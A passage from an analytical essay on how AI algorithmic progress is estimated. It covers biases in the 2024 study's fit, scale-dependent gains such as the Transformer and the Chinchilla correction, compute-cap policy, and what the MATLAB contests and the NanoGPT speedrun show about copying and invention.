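Here c is the time coefficient, equal to β g_D, and ε is a developer's unrecorded advantage over the average for its year. The rate of progress is c / β. Because the fit leaves out ε, it attributes the effect of ε to whichever recorded quantity is correlated with ε. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

The bias can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the methods' effect to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let a developer lead the market with less data, the fit underestimates β and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and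 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact size of the bias seriously, because it depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

The 2024 estimate may have been too high, because Ho and colleagues put β at 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put it at about 0.37. With the higher value and the same time coefficient, efficiency in using data would double about every seven years instead of every nine months. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch but explained it differently, noting that around 80% of their models with known compute fall between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, and that the competing scaling laws have similar slopes over much of that range. Whitfill accepts that the studies could differ for many reasons besides selection. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating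 rebuttal" of his own paper.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

The 2024 formula includes the amount of text a model was trained on (D) but not the quality of that text. If developers replace raw web pages with carefully chosen text, the loss falls while D stays the same, so the improvement shows up in the time trend. Ho and colleagues say that their model can't separate better data from better use of data.

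Changing the training data can have a large effect. In one experiment they cite, researchers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix of a 1.3-billion-parameter model while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The model's perplexity on the WikiText test fell from 8.27 to 5.59. On their main estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so this change lowered it as much as nearly four years of progress would.

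Changes in testing can also look like progress. Splitting words into fragments cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30%, equivalent to more than three years of progress. Ho and colleagues reply that most such differences act as noise, and that ordinary year-to-year changes in testing are too small to explain a steady 10% annual fall. When they added vocabulary size to the formula, the halving time was 8.0 months, close to their main result. Their reply works well for changes that come and go, but is less convincing for a switch that most of the field made at about the same time. They acknowledge that the move to word fragments may exaggerate progress from the first GPT model onwards.

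Data has probably become more important since then. The Epoch AI review attributes most of the recent software progress to better data, and notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. The experiments by Patel and Han described earlier also suggest that data has become more important.

A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough breakdown of one well-documented case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests how the factor of 600 might divide:

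| Source | Suggested gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Tuning to the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

The factors are guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total, and nobody has measured them separately on nanochat. Still, they show how little we can learn from a headline rate about the sources of progress. The cost halved every nine months, a rate similar to the result for language models in 2024, but if the guesses are right, the learning algorithms alone would account for an improvement of only 26% a year.

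The objection doesn't matter for some purposes. To estimate how much compute a given capability will require next year, one can count better data and better algorithms together. The distinction between them matters more for predicting how long the gains will last. Distillation, for example, lets a developer match an existing model with much less compute, but Anson Ho notes that it doesn't let a developer reach higher capabilities with the largest compute budget to date. He also doubts that data explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

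### New ideas and the spread of old ones

The fit includes the date each model appeared but not the dates its methods were invented. Suppose one design is ten times as efficient as its rival, and the share of published models using it rises from a tenth in 2018 to nine-tenths in 2022. The average base-10 log of the efficiency gain then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, which corresponds to a 6.3-fold increase in efficiency. A time trend fitted to these models would show progress of 58% a year, even though nobody had a new idea after 2018.

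Something like this may have happened in the data behind the 2024 study, which contained 103 Transformers and 127 other models. The published version of the paper raises the estimate of the Transformer's own contribution from roughly 7× to 9.6×. Ho and colleagues also tried to measure progress among the other models alone, to see how much remained without the spread of the Transformer, but those models provided too little data. The published 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative value means that algorithms were getting worse.

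An old idea can also raise the residual without being more widely adopted, if its advantage grows as models get larger. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this effect. The essay estimates that, apart from the Transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data, improvements in the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably total less than 10×, or about 30% a year. Ho and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation ignored such effects. They did test formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time and found little evidence of such changes, though few of their models were large.

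Copying between developers also complicates the estimate. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes frontier progress from catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to match what a leading model has already done. Followers know that the goal is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. Scher measured catch-up by choosing a capability level, finding the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and drawing a line through those models.

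For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across capability levels was 16× a year and a weighted average was 57×. Individual levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year. One critic objected that a method this sensitive to the choice of level was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The critic still thought the method overstated catch-up, because later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and often use more compute when answering, but predicted a fall of about 13× over the following year for one capability level.

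### How far the estimates move

Anson Ho compares these studies in a review for Epoch AI. Their central estimates run from 3× a year in the 2024 study to 16× in Scher's, and their error bars together extend from about 1.1× to 300×. The 2024 study's interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year after an update to its data. Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, but fixing it made little difference. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

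Studies using different methods keep finding fast algorithmic progress, and Ho doubts that this is a coincidence. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies draw on overlapping data and share several assumptions, and some measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three widely quoted halving times of six to eight months. Two are for the compute needed for training, and the third is for the cost of running a finished model, which can fall quickly when developers distil large models into small ones.

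Comparing individual models is useful here because it doesn't require fitting a trend over time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scored substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Ho estimates the improvement at 2× to 5× a year. Since compute was about the same, the improvement must have come from the data or the algorithm, but the comparison doesn't show which.

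Developers might also have tuned their models to well-known tests, which would inflate estimates based on benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked this by estimating models' capability separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on ones they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which equals about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily have arisen by chance. Such tuning therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the measured trend.

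Ho raises another doubt about his own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks much of the gap comes from better data and from methods that help more at larger compute budgets, but he isn't convinced that these explain all of it.

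The 80% interval from Ho and colleagues is wide enough that either compute or software could be the larger source of progress. If training compute doubles every six months, the historical pace they used, it grows 4× a year. Software would then account for 33% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency improved 2× a year, 62% if it improved 10×, and 74% if it improved 50×. Adding more models of the same kind won't necessarily narrow the interval, because larger samples don't remove the bias that Whitfill describes. He recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random or, failing that, historical cases in which a developer's compute budget changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its algorithms.

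## Ideas whose value grows with compute

A *scale-dependent improvement* is a method whose efficiency gain grows or shrinks as training compute grows. Most estimates from benchmark histories instead give an algorithm the same efficiency gain for small and large models. If scale-dependent improvements are common, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from using a few older ones with more compute.

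Scaling laws make the effect easy to calculate. The reducible loss is the part of a model's loss that more compute can remove. Suppose it falls as a power of training compute C under both an old method and a new one:

> old method: reducible loss = u × C^(−a)
>
> new method: reducible loss = v × C^(−b)

Here u and v are constants, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the loss falls. The efficiency gain depends on C′, the compute that the old method needs to match the new method's loss at C. Setting the two losses equal and solving for C′ gives:

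> C′ = (u/v)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)
>
> efficiency gain = C′ / C = (u/v)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, without any further new ideas. With b/a = 1.2, each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, and a millionfold rise multiplies it by about 16. A method that is half as efficient as its rival on a small budget would then be eight times as efficient on a budget a million times larger.

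Ho and colleagues modeled capability as k ln F + q, where F is training compute, and assumed that better software raises q. An appendix considers the case where it raises k instead. The efficiency gain then grows with F, as it does with the two loss curves. Checking this would take models of frontier quality trained on very different budgets, and Ho and colleagues left it for future work.

### How one switch can look like steady invention

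Suppose every developer switches to the new method in the same year and nobody improves it afterwards. Training compute grows 4× a year, so after ten years it has grown about a millionfold and the method's advantage has grown 16-fold. A researcher who compares each year's models with the old method will measure efficiency rising 32% a year for ten years, which on a chart looks like a steady series of small inventions.

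A fitted time trend can make the same mistake. If the data included many recent models trained on small budgets, those models would be no better than earlier ones with the same method and budget, and the fit would find no progress. Real datasets contain few such models, because training budgets have tended to grow over time. The formula from the 2024 language-model study also used the same scaling exponents for every model. If a fit of that kind settled on an exponent halfway between a and b, models using the new method would beat its predictions by a wider margin each year. The fit would attribute that difference, 13% a year in this example, to the time trend.

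The part of the gain that grows with compute is an interaction between the method and compute, like the one between the new program and the new machine in the opening section. Suppose the new method gives a 6× gain at the starting budget. In base-10 logarithms, the growth in compute alone contributes 6.0, the method alone contributes 0.8 (all it would have contributed if compute had never grown), and the interaction adds 1.2. Calculated as a residual, the algorithm's share is the method's 0.8 plus the whole interaction, or 25% of the total. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the method and compute, which lowers the algorithm's share to 17%.

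### What the experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in real language models. They wanted to account for the 22,000× gain that the 2024 study estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributed.

Most components mattered little. Choosing among three popular learning-rate schedules, which set how fast a model adjusts during training, changed efficiency by less than 5%. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, mattered more, and moving it earlier in each layer improved efficiency by 87%. Replacing SGD, an older training procedure, with the now standard AdamW multiplied efficiency by 1.67. All the tested changes together gave the 7.9× gain reported earlier.

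Some improvements are hard to test on tiny models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at no more than 2×. A badly chosen tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, can raise the compute needed for training by 68%. In the first version of the paper, the researchers put the gain from better datasets at about 3×. Together, these gains come to less than another 10×, which leaves the small-scale total below 100×.

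The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same collection of web text, tuning the learning rate for each design. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy loss target and 26 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The latest version, from November 2026, reports scaling exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Their ratio is 1.39, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the Transformer's efficiency advantage by about 2.4.

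The gains from later refinements did not appear to grow with compute. A modern Transformer improved with scale at nearly the same rate as one without several post-2017 changes, and Transformers trained with SGD improved at nearly the same rate as those trained with AdamW. The researchers didn't run scaling tests on each refinement separately, so a growing gain from one could in principle have offset a shrinking gain from another.

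*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) had reached a similar view with a cruder method. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted published advances into those that help at any scale and those that need large amounts of compute. On a 165-million-parameter model, three advances of the first kind gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. He estimated the Transformer's gain at 10–50× with large amounts of compute. The team tested only one model size, so the classification is based mainly on where each method appears in the literature.

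### A mistake that became expensive

The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting an error. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text, which put most of any increase into the model. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the error to the small size of Kaplan's models, to parameters his team had not counted, and to a training setting they had held fixed.

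Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake without training anything. They took the Chinchilla scaling law as correct, worked out the loss that a model divided according to Kaplan's rule would reach, and then found how much compute a correctly divided run would need to reach the same loss. For a budget of 10^24 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Their formula yields these gains from the correction:

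| Training compute (operations) | Gain from the correct division |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^18 | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

The two rules nearly agree around the compute budgets Kaplan's team used, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake sooner. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

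Calling this an 18× algorithmic advance is odd, because if Kaplan's team had correctly divided compute between model size and training data in 2020, later models would have been just as good and there would have been no gain to measure.

### How the total changed between versions

Gundlach and colleagues combined all these gains and extrapolated them to the largest training runs of 2023:

| | First version | Latest version |
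|---|---|---|
| Tested changes at small scale | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Log share of the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
| Factor still missing from 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

The abstract of Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 paper still has the 6,930× figure. The first version also extended the calculation to 2025 and reached 21,400×, with 68% of the log gain coming from the switch to Transformers.

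The halved total weakens the paper's claim to have explained the whole 22,000×, but it is easier to reconcile with other evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* described the first version's near-perfect match to that figure as puzzling, because the match left out methods that let models handle long documents, which should account for some of the progress. The lower total leaves more of the 22,000× to be explained by those methods and by better data.

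The share barely moved, and it's the more important result. Even so, both figures depend heavily on the two fitted exponents. Going from 10^15 to 10^22 operations, a small change in the LSTM's exponent has a large effect on how much the Transformer's advantage grows:

| LSTM exponent | Transformer exponent | Growth in the Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 0.093 | 3,200× |
| 0.067 | 0.093 | 520× |
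| 0.072 | 0.093 | 110× |

The LSTM's exponent is also harder to check than the Transformer's. The first version's estimate for the Transformer, 0.094, falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how LSTMs scale. They concede that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. This is plausible, since researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap. Both exponents also depend on the assumed irreducible loss. The first version set it at 1.9, but other studies have found values from 1.68 to 2.01.

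The conclusion also covers much larger scales than the experiments tested. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho largely accepts the argument, although it undercuts how people had read his own 2024 estimate. But he notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations and that the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. Scale dependence might itself change with scale. He recognizes that the project had limited compute and would like someone to give the team more.

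### Progress relative to what?

The exponent a in the formula comes from the reference method, so changing the reference changes the measured rate of progress. This is why the mixture-of-experts models in the opening section kept improving relative to the LSTM but not relative to an ordinary Transformer. They scale more steeply than the LSTM, and the researchers assume they scale at the same rate as the Transformer.

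A developer in 2026 has no use for an improvement over the LSTM. A forecast that efficiency will keep rising relative to the LSTM could be correct even if developers gain nothing over the models they already have.

The flat comparison may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the mixture-of-experts advantage grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10^22 operations and the other 20× at 10^20. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post from the MIT lab behind the study, argues that these models are often trained on too little text in comparisons. The commenter reads one set of experiments as showing a 3× gain when an eighth of the network is active and a 6× gain when a thirty-second is. If so, progress relative to the ordinary Transformer isn't zero, and the scale-dependent share is higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer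 recipes might be scale-dependent, but those recipes fall outside the years they studied.

Ideas can also lose value as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought mentions, found that filtering the training text helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. A small-scale ablation would overstate the value of such a method at large scale.

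### Did compute drive the progress or steer the research?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress may have looked steady because the compute budgets of leading models grew steadily, at 4.2× a year. A few scale-dependent methods would have turned that growth into a smooth rise in efficiency. If so, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs.

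Forethought quantifies the effect using the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400× with growing compute budgets, but only 155× with compute held at 10^18 operations. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of the 155× still comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer. The scale-independent changes in the first version together give about 2.6×, which over eight years would be a doubling roughly every six years.

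Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of the argument in an appendix. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T:

> capability = A × T

They consider an alternative in which large-scale algorithms need large budgets to work:

> capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing, because capability stays at T² until compute grows, no matter how many good ideas researchers have.

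They also reply that researchers may have found large-scale methods *because* compute was growing. If compute were fixed, nobody would have much incentive to look for an architecture that helps only with a thousand times more compute, and nobody could test one. Researchers would look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If this is right, the history of AI shows what researchers found while compute was growing, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could find if it stopped growing.

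The known cases fit both accounts. Josephson describes multi-query attention, a 2019 method that saves memory. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and it became important only when models grew. This could be evidence that compute makes ideas valuable. It could also mean that the field adopted the idea when it began to need it, and would have adopted a different one if its needs had been different. The belated Chinchilla correction can also be read either way.

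Progress on small fixed targets is more useful evidence. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of the fall. They attribute it to algorithms, but training time also falls when chips get faster, and in the rough breakdown of nanochat's cost described earlier, much of a similar gain came from hardware and better data. The remaining gain is still larger than the 2.6× from scale-independent changes, which somewhat supports the idea that people find small-scale improvements when they look for them.

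DeepSeek-V3 is a less clear case. Josephson compares its final training run, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours on export-restricted chips, with the 30.8 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips that Meta used for its largest LLaMA 3.1 model. DeepSeek seems to have responded to a shortage of compute by finding more efficient methods. But Josephson says the most important of these methods work best at large scale, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is small only in comparison with Meta's run.

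*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the history differently, into improvements to the learning algorithm, better data, methods for handling long documents, and engineering that fits the training run to the hardware. This engineering can make training perhaps 20× more efficient than a careless first attempt, but the gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

That last category complicates the claim that most algorithmic progress comes from compute. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys many more, and communication delays cut the figure to 40%. Its engineers invent a way to get back to 60%. An outside observer sees a lot of compute growth and no algorithmic progress, although the larger set of chips would have done a third less useful work without the invention. If the company instead counts the recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and multiplies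 it by its full growth in compute, it counts the same gain twice. The essay suggests that this kind of double counting may explain a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithms improve about 4× a year.

Neither account explains everything. Ho points out in his February 2026 review that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Forethought expects post-training with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to be scale-dependent, because a model must solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models solve few. However, nobody has measured how the gain from this training varies with compute.

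### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If compute growth has driven most of the progress, a government cap on training runs at today's largest size would immediately stop the growth in the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM and in the value of the Chinchilla correction. In the latest version's figures, the other gains total about 2.6× over eleven years, or 9% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* implies a somewhat faster rate, with up to about 30% a year from the learning algorithm, plus engineering gains that level off and data gains that might not.

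If researchers choose what to work on based on the compute they have, a cap on compute would slow progress at first, but progress would partly recover as they turned to methods suited to the capped budget. Many of those methods might be useless on larger budgets, just as some large-scale methods are useless on small ones.

Forethought pictures separate pools of ideas, each of which becomes available when training runs reach a certain size. If compute were capped, progress would depend on how rich the current pool was and how much of it researchers had already explored. A cap imposed just after a large jump in compute might leave years of discoveries to make. Forethought therefore thinks scale dependence could make a software-only acceleration of AI either less or more likely. Readers of the MIT lab's post divided along the same lines. One concluded that such an acceleration would be slow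 at best, and another replied that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can say what a third would do.

The policy conclusions are less ambiguous. Some proposals to cap training runs would also restrict algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If most of that fall depends on growing compute budgets, Forethought argues, a cap would stay effective for longer without restrictions on research. Restricting algorithmic research while letting compute grow would work badly, because with enough compute even a clumsy version of the Transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

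A cap on single training runs would not freeze search compute, though, because developers could use their spare chips to run more experiments. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, argues that developers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of top-end chips. Some methods do carry over from much smaller runs, including the optimiser Muon, which came out of a contest for small models. A freeze on all compute would also prevent the extra experiments, so it would probably slow progress more than a cap on single runs.

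Ho wants ablations at larger scales. Repeating the LSTM and Transformer runs at 10^20 operations or more would show whether the measured exponents still hold. This would test whether past improvements depended on scale, but not whether researchers could have found other improvements, because both accounts agree on the history.

Separating the effect of research direction from the effect of compute requires changing what researchers are trying to achieve. Two sets of teams could start with the same training recipe and equal staff and compute for experiments. One set would try to improve a training run of fixed size, while the other would work on a run whose budget grew every few months. Each team's methods would then be used in training runs at both the fixed size and the largest size. If the fixed-budget teams kept finding large gains at their own scale, the direction of research would explain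 much of the historical pattern. If they stopped finding gains while the other teams' gains kept growing, compute would be the better explanation.

The experiment would be expensive because the fixed size would have to be large enough that earlier researchers hadn't already studied it thoroughly. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related trial that would give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, and suggest AI agents as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. Agents would make it easier to run many teams, but they would start with what they had learned from papers written while compute was growing.

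## What contest records show about copying and invention

Benchmark histories show how fast AI models improved but seldom where the improvements came from. Contests with open code are better for studying that, because the goal stays fixed and each record comes with its program. Anyone can compare that program with the previous leader's to see what the author kept, what they changed and how much the change improved the result.

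### Tweaks and leaps in the MATLAB contests

MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, ran 19 online contests between 1998 and 2012. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analyses all 47,967 entries. Each contest lasted about a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so contestants looked for good approximate answers. The score depended mainly on the quality of the answer and the program's speed. For most of each contest, anyone could read and copy any scored program.

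On average, the best entry in a contest scored 40 times better than the first entry. Only about 6% of entries beat the leading entry at the time.

To measure copying, the researchers treated each program as a collection of lines. The similarity of entries i and k is

> similarity = 2 × Σ min(x_ij, x_kj) / Σ (x_ij + x_kj)

where x_ij is the number of times line j appears in entry i, and both sums run over all distinct lines. Identical programs score 1, and programs with no line in common score 0. If a 120-line entry keeps 90 lines from a 100-line leader, the similarity is 2 × 90 / 220, or 0.82.

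Contestants copied heavily. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the program then in the lead, and at least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. Most programs that took the lead closely resembled the one they replaced, but a few shared almost nothing with it. Miu and colleagues therefore distinguished *tweaks*, which modify the leading program slightly, from *leaps*, which replace most of it.

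Contestants submitted two or three tweaks for every leap. Among entries that took the lead, tweaks outnumbered leaps 16 to 1, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to succeed. But successful leaps gained more, averaging 0.0033 on a scale normalised across contests, against 0.0003 for successful tweaks. Their gains also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.0171 against 0.0022. Among entries that failed to take the lead, the most original tended to score worst.

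For every successful leap there were 16 successful tweaks, which gained an average of 0.0003 each, or 0.0048 in total. By this rough estimate, tweaks supplied about 60% of the improvement and leaps about 40%. Leaps gained about 1.4 to 2 times as much per attempt as tweaks, because their size more than made up for their low success rate. This comparison overstates the advantage of leaps, since writing a new program takes longer than editing an old one. The scale also uses differences in score rather than logarithms, which gives more weight to early improvements.

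The formula compares text, so it can be a poor guide to invention. It would class a copy of the leader's entry with every variable renamed as a leap, and a one-line change based on a brilliant idea as a tweak. Miu and colleagues also found that successful leaps took lines from an average of three recent entries, compared with two for successful tweaks, which suggests that many leaps rearranged old code.

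Many contestants deserve credit for a winning program. The researchers traced each line back to the entry that introduced it and found that successful entries contained lines from 19 contestants on average. Most contestants copied from only a few recent entries, but those entries already combined the work of many people.

In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), the same four researchers credited progress in the contests mainly to "pragmatists", who switched between copying and innovating, rather than to habitual innovators or habitual copiers. This progress is hard to divide between inventive people and imitators because the people who contributed most did both.

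### A race to train a small language model

The *NanoGPT speedrun* is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its organizer, Jordan (2024), gives the rules in the contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 set the first record, at 45 minutes.

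Entrants may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the streams of training and test text. Because results vary from run to run, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. A November 2024 copy of the rules, which BlinkDL kept in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, limits the model to 124 million active parameters per token, a limit absent from the February 2025 rules.

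Fixing the hardware removes faster chips from the measured gain, but some of the preparation is untimed. In February 2025, compiling the program took around five untimed minutes, and the training run took three. After record 21, the organisers banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but added 25 minutes of untimed preparation. That ban and a stricter warm-up rule raised the standing record from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes, even though no program had become worse.

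The three-minute program trained on 0.73 billion tokens, while Karpathy's used 10 billion. Training time fell 15-fold and the number of tokens 14-fold, so the time per token hardly changed. Nearly all of the early gain therefore came from learning more from each token. Entrants' faster code did little more than offset the extra work their new methods required.

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near three minutes for about half a year, until July 2025. After that it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, partly through methods that nobody had published outside the contest.

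### Where the speedrun's ideas came from

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a classification of the contest's first 77 records. Those records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a gain of 31×. A METR researcher went through the code changes and descriptions with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and labelled each record by provenance:

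| Provenance | Meaning | Example | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applies a technique from a paper or library directly | Switching to the Flash Attention 3 library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | Builds on existing work with significant changes | Using a pattern of connections from image networks in a Transformer | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6× | 14% |

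By this count, people who brought in or reworked existing ideas produced about six-sevenths of the progress.

METR also rated how hard each idea was to find, on a scale from "shallow" (such as tuning a setting) through "moderate" and "deep" to "breakthrough". Shallow and moderate ideas together accounted for about 21× of the 31× gain, or 89% on a log scale.

Invention accounted for more of the progress in the later records. Only one of the first 20 records counted as invented, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon, the early invention, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of 1.26×, or about 9% of the log gain over the first 20 records. The remaining inventions must have contributed about 1.27×, or roughly a third of the log gain since. Entrants had started with a plain program and many published improvements to try, and they relied more on their own ideas once they had used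 up the easy published ones.

As in the MATLAB contests, a few records mattered far more than the rest, with five of the 77 accounting for nearly half of the log gain. But most of the big steps in the speedrun were not inventions. The largest, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, combined four changes that Jordan lists as architectural modernisation. Another came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released part of the PyTorch library. Of the five, METR gives only Muon as an example of invention.

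Software libraries deserve more attention than they get in the provenance labels. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the times of all the records since January 2025, and Jordan lists the earlier ones. According to these lists, the switch to FlexAttention and three PyTorch upgrades together made training 1.6 times faster. That equals the gain from everything METR counts as invented in the speedrun. The libraries' developers did invent things, but their inventions count as imports for the speedrun.

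### How new was Muon?

An *optimizer* is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Common optimizers such as Adam scale the change to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It starts from G, a running average of the changes that would reduce the error, and writes it as

> G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V hold directions and the numbers in S measure how strongly the change pushes along each of them. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, which sets all the numbers in S close to 1, so that directions with a weak signal get about as much weight as directions with a strong one.

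Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales G down to a matrix X and repeats this step five times:

> X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

Each repetition pushes the strengths towards a range of about 0.68 to 1.13 instead of exactly 1. Jordan found that this imprecision hardly matters and that allowing it makes the procedure faster. A model trained with Muon learns about as much from each token as a model trained with its predecessor learned from 1.5 tokens, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

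METR rates Muon a breakthrough, partly because developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. It is the best example of invention in the contest, but by Jordan's own account it builds on a long line of earlier work. The iteration it uses goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using that iteration to speed up Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper, which led to the experiments that produced Muon. Many of the practical choices came from an earlier speed contest in image recognition.

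Someone who knew this history could reasonably label Muon "adapted". Invention's share of the 31× would then fall from 14% to 7%, and adaptation's would rise to 38%. The same argument applies to record 62, which saved 5.3% by storing information about pairs of adjacent tokens in a lookup table. METR describes it as an invention that combined a 2017 idea with ideas from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If both records counted as adaptations, invention's share would fall to about 5%.

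So we can't tell from the labels how much of the speedrun's progress was new. They are better evidence that very little of it came from ideas without close precedents, since even the strictest of these relabellings only reclassifies some of the progress from invention to adaptation.

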